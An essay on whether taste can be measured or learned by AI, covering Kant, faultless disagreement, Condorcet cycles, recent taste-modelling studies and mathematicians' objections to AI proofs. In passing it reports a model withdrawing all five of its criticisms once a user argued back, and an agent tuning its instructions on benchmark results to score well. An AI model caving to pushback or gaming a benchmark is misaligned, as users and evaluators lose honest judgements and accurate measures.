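Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), distinguished finding something pleasant from finding it beautiful. People who call a wine pleasant will readily add "to me", but people who call a poem beautiful expect others to agree. They cannot prove that the poem is beautiful, because no rule determines a poem's beauty from its features, so everyone has to read the poem and respond to it. Kant says that even a hundred people praising a poem cannot make someone who doesn't find it beautiful agree inwardly.

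Ten thousand agents would be in the same position as the hundred voices. Their praise for the quarrel might give the novelist a reason to reread it, and they could point out a rhythm or an echo the novelist had missed, but they could not respond to it for the novelist. If Kant is right, a verifiable reward for beauty is impossible, though a model could still learn to predict which poems people will call beautiful.

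Kant did think that taste could improve. In one of his examples, a young poet is sure a poem is beautiful and ignores the criticism of friends and the public. Years later, after more practice, the poet responds to the poem differently and comes to agree with the critics, although there are no more of them than before.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Many people now hold that two people can disagree about taste without either being wrong. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel defines such a disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake.

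The definition is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose one editor believes that the quarrel is the better opening and another believes it isn't. Whether the claim is simply true or simply false, one of them is mistaken. Philosophers have responded to this problem in several ways.

| View | What happens when the editors disagree | What a large search could establish |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fact about which opening is better | One editor is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which | Evidence about the fact, such as whether informed judges converge |
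| Each editor is describing a personal liking | Both are right, but they aren't contradicting each other | What each editor likes |
| The claim is true or false only relative to a standard | They contradict each other, and each is right by their own standard | Which opening is better by each standard |

On the last view, which Kölbel favours, agents could write down a thousand standards, each giving different weights to energy, restraint, clarity and so on, and work out the verdict under each. The quarrel might win under 900 of them. That would be useful to a publisher who wants to please many kinds of reader, but it wouldn't make the other hundred standards mistaken, and a different list of standards could give a different count.

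A search also couldn't prove that a disagreement is faultless. The case for faultless disagreement would be stronger if the editors still disagreed after debate and trials with readers had removed every error anyone could find. But someone who believes the question has a shared right answer could always reply that a subtler mistake remains.

### Majorities that run in a circle

A publisher could give up on finding the better opening and print the one that most readers prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that there may be no such option. Suppose the novelist adds a third opening, a letter from the dead man, and three readers rank all three openings.

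| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Weather | Quarrel | Letter |
| Ben | Quarrel | Letter | Weather |
| Chloe | Letter | Weather | Quarrel |

Suppose three readers compare three possible openings for a book: the weather, a quarrel and a letter. Ana and Chloe prefer the weather to the quarrel, Ana and Ben prefer the quarrel to the letter, and Ben and Chloe prefer the letter to the weather. Whichever opening the publisher prints, two of the three readers would have preferred the same alternative. Each reader's preferences are consistent, so checking each reader separately for contradictions would not reveal the problem.

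More data doesn't help. If three million readers split evenly among these three rankings, each majority is two-thirds, and the publisher can measure it to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but each opening still loses to one of the others. A scheme that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second ends in a three-way tie. In a knockout tournament, the opening that skips the first round always wins.

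If there are very many readers and every ranking is equally likely, about 9 percent of sets of three options have no option that a majority prefers to each of the others. For ten options the figure is about 49 percent, so a search that keeps adding good candidates makes it more likely that there is no winner. Real preferences are less random than this. If readers differ only in how much action they like, and each prefers the openings closest to their own ideal, the middle reader's favourite beats every alternative. Agents could check which of these cases a publisher's readers are closer to before anyone relies on a ranking.

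### Fifteen choices from each researcher

A consistent person has no such circles, so one person's taste is a better-defined target. In October 2026, *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* described a way to learn it from very few choices. A language model scores every research proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The scores are the same for everyone, and researchers differ in what they make of them. For two proposals whose scores differ by *x*, a researcher's preference is

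$$U=w^{\top}x+\sum_r \alpha_r\,\phi_r$$

where *w* holds the weights that the researcher gives to the criteria. The second term adds conditional rules, such as one that might reward a new method only if the proposal states its computing costs. Here *φ<sub>r</sub>* is the difference in how far rule *r* applies to the two proposals, and *α<sub>r</sub>* is the rule's strength. A positive *U* means that the researcher prefers the first proposal.

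Suppose, ignoring the rules, that the first proposal is two points more novel and one point less general than the second. A researcher who weights novelty at 0.5 and generality at 0.8 gets 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and prefers the first proposal. Another who gives generality the same weight but novelty only 0.3 gets 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and prefers the second.

Fifteen choices are too few to fit all this from scratch, so the method starts from a model of typical preferences. During that model's training, a "teacher" sees what happened after each proposal, including the finished paper and its citations. When the "student" misjudges a proposal, the teacher rewrites the student's scoring guide, rules and notes. The student sees only the proposal and earlier literature, and a screening step rejects revisions that reveal the outcome. Three AI models voted on the right answers about typical preferences after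 seeing the later evidence, so these answers reflect the models' interpretation of what happened, not scientists' opinions.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for training and 10 for testing. A test prediction counted only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders, and choices the researchers felt sure of counted for more. Tossing one coin per pair would score 0.5. The new method scored 0.693, compared with 0.479 for a language model given the 15 choices in its prompt.

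The model of typical preferences accounted for most of that success. It scored 0.680 by itself, so the personal part added about one correct answer in 70. In a separate run with a smaller model, the score rose from 0.538 with no personal choices to 0.613 with 15, so personal data may matter more when the starting score is lower.

Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. A model of typical preferences makes the same prediction for both people, so it must be wrong about one of them on each of those five, and predicting both correctly requires personal data. The personal models predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of the five. Across all ten pairs, switching from the typical model to the personal models raised the number of correct predictions from 4 to 8 for one researcher but lowered it from 7 to 6 for the other.

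### Two students and 2,000 ideas

More data from each person should make individual tastes easier to tell apart. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which two PhD students and three AI models each rated the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas from −2 to 2. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then tested all five on idea requests left out of the training. The table shows how often a reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a student had rated higher.

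| Source of the training ratings | Predicting student 1 | Predicting student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Student 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| The three AI models | 54–67% | 46–62% |

Each student's own model did best, but the other student's model was only two to five points behind. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both students, and much of it was missing from the AI raters' judgements. The comparison slightly inflates the score of each student's own model, because the researchers used the same test requests to decide when to stop training it.

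Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model to propose ideas. A second model rewrote every idea in plain language before scoring, so that salesmanship wouldn't raise its score, and a third deducted points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work. The deductions mattered because a model of someone's taste can be overoptimised like any other score. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, preferred the full system's ideas to those of a version trained without the deductions in 69 of 76 comparisons.

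One student preferred their own system's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much larger but older model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did so in 17 of 30. If both had chosen at random, their combined total would have been at least that high about 8 percent of the time. The students did not compare their own system with the one trained for the other student, so nobody knows whether the ideas suited them personally or were simply better. The AI raters did make this comparison, and each preferred its own system.

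### Guessing who wrote the tweet

Ratings record what people say they like when asked. Alexandre's *Agentic Taste Modeling* tests whether an agent can predict what people will recommend unprompted. The test covers five prolific Twitter users and 980 books, films, organisations and other things mentioned in July 2024. The user being modelled endorsed about a fifth of these, and that user's frequent contacts endorsed the rest, which are labelled "neutral". The agent reads the user's tweets up to June 2024, without web access, and gives a probability for each label.

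Always answering "neutral" is right 80 percent of the time, and every model did worse than that when given a plain description of the task. After a coding agent studied the logs and twice rewrote the instructions, mostly to correct overconfidence, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85 percent. It gave an endorsed item a higher probability than a neutral one about 84 percent of the time. The agent used results from the benchmark itself to rewrite the instructions, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

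The agent's final instructions are to work out who probably wrote the tweet. This is a sensible way to score well, but it differs from judging what the user would like. If a friend recommends an album that the user has never heard and would love, the correct answer is "neutral". A recommender needs to find such albums, but it loses points on the benchmark for doing so.

### When recommendations change the reader

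Alexandre's users wrote their tweets long before the agents made any predictions, so the predictions could not have affected what they wrote. A system in daily use can influence the choices it is predicting. The quantum researchers' method also ran in a live tool for exploring proposals, where 20 researchers engaged more with its rankings than with a simpler model's. Their clicks shaped what the tool offered next.

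A simple model shows why this weakens later endorsement as a check. Suppose a reader's taste for action, *t*, runs from 0 to 100, and each recommended book moves it a fraction *λ* of the way towards the book's own level, *a*. After *n* such books,

$$t_n-a=(1-\lambda)^n\,(t_0-a)$$

Suppose *λ* is 0.05 and the reader starts at 40. If a system wrongly estimates that the reader wants 70 and recommends fifty books at that level, the reader ends up at about 68. If it wrongly estimates 10, the same reader ends up at about 12. In both cases the reader endorses the system's choices, so the system looks accurate.

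Seeing a painting repeatedly does not always make people like it more. James Cutting showed students little-known Impressionist paintings during lectures and found in 2003 that they came to like the ones they had seen more often. But in 2013, in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Aaron Meskin and colleagues reported that students liked paintings by the commercially popular artist Thomas Kinkade less after seeing them repeatedly. Exposure may therefore sometimes help people see how good a painting is, as well as make them like it more.

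A large platform could test whether readers' endorsements depend on the books or on the order in which they read them. It could give one random group of readers a year of spare, quiet novels followed by a year of eventful ones, and give another group the same books in the opposite order. If both groups ended up preferring the quiet novels, their endorsements would be evidence about the books. If each group preferred whatever it had read most recently, the endorsements would mostly reflect the reading order. A third group, given no recommendations, would show how much taste changes without them.

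Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether a change in taste was for the better. Good teachers also change what their students enjoy, and few people would want back the taste they had at fifteen. But a reader may give opposite verdicts before and after the change, like Hume's reader at twenty and at fifty. Agents can predict both verdicts, though deciding which should count is another judgement of taste, or perhaps of ethics.

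### Taste as refusal

Some critics think that predicting what people like does not capture taste. An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that taste consists mainly of rejecting things and standing by those rejections when others object. Companies sell AI models to everyone, so the models have to accommodate everyone. A model that praises spring to one user and autumn to another prefers neither. The essay's author sent it to Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and withdrew all five when the author argued back.

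The complaint is about a real weakness, but it is easy to measure. A tester can ask a model to choose between two openings, object without giving a reason, and count how often it switches its choice. Training can reduce such reversals, as it did for factual questions in the experiment with the Bayesian truth serum. One reader replied that the essay had in effect supplied a recipe for giving AI taste. The author concedes that models aren't intrinsically incapable of taste and blames commercial pressure, which would matter less for a judge model that a publisher used privately.

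Steadiness alone isn't taste, though. In the essay's examples, Nabokov and Woolf each had reasons that fitted a whole way of reading, which suggests that a tester would also have to check whether a model's refusals fit together like that.

### What a solved problem stands for

The critics with the most standing in their own field are mathematicians. Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Terence Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a statement in which 25 Fields Medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be good landmarks because people could solve them only by finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing solutions ever faster will cut this process short.

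This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole science. A correct proof was a reliable sign of understanding when people needed understanding to find one, but agents with a proof checker can now produce one without it. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reported that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) quotes Tao as writing that the problem had been solved "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained".

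Gowers (2026) gives a good illustration in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, where he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and took the differences between neighbours, which are 1, 7, 19, 37. The differences between those are 6, 12, 18, and the differences between those are always 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*!. This didn't prove the theorem, but when he met the subject later, he understood it much better because he had discovered it himself.

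Gowers declined to sign because he disagrees about the goal. Some mathematicians value understanding as a means to solving problems, while others value solving problems as a means to understanding. He sees a spectrum between the two and doesn't want to tell anyone, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. This is close to a faultless disagreement among experts about what mathematics is for, and more proofs would not resolve it.

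Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects on other grounds in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and a community could interpret AI proofs the same way.

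Part of this dispute could be tested. One group of graduate students could study an AI proof with the best explanation that agents can write, while another group spends the same time attempting the problem themselves. Both groups would then try new problems in the same area. If the first group did better, being handed proofs by AI would look less worrying. A mathematician who thinks working towards a proof is worthwhile in itself would not change their mind, and would not be misreading the results.

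### Living with works

Essayists make a similar case about the arts. Tasha Young, for example, describes taste as the by-product of countless hours spent looking at things for pleasure and asking why they have the effect they do. On this account, taste depends on having feelings and asking what caused them. A model trained on other people's verdicts would learn those verdicts without having the feelings that prompted them.

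The usual reply is that people also learn taste from examples and feedback. The critic Celine Nguyen's essay *Why We Like Things* (2026) describes how nineteenth-century Britain set out to teach it. British manufacturers were losing the luxury market to France, and in 1835 the politician William Ewart persuaded Parliament to investigate. Public design schools and museums such as the V&A followed. People disagreed about the method, and the Arts and Crafts movement wanted designers to return to handwork, but both sides assumed taste could be taught. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already absorb judgements of taste, from literary criticism to people's ratings of their responses.

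The reply is convincing about the expert standard and about forecasts, since a student and a model can both learn from examples which chairs a teacher will praise. It is weaker against Kant, who thought the young poet's taste improved only when the poet's own response changed. We don't know whether anything in a model corresponds to such a response, and we couldn't tell from how accurately the model predicts the teacher's praise.

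Young's argument also points to a gap in the training data. Ratings and clicks mostly record first impressions. People who have known a book for years may value it for qualities they missed at first, but few datasets record these later opinions. A publisher could collect them by asking the same readers about the same novel after a week, a year and ten years. Agents could help analyse the answers, but collecting them would still take ten years.
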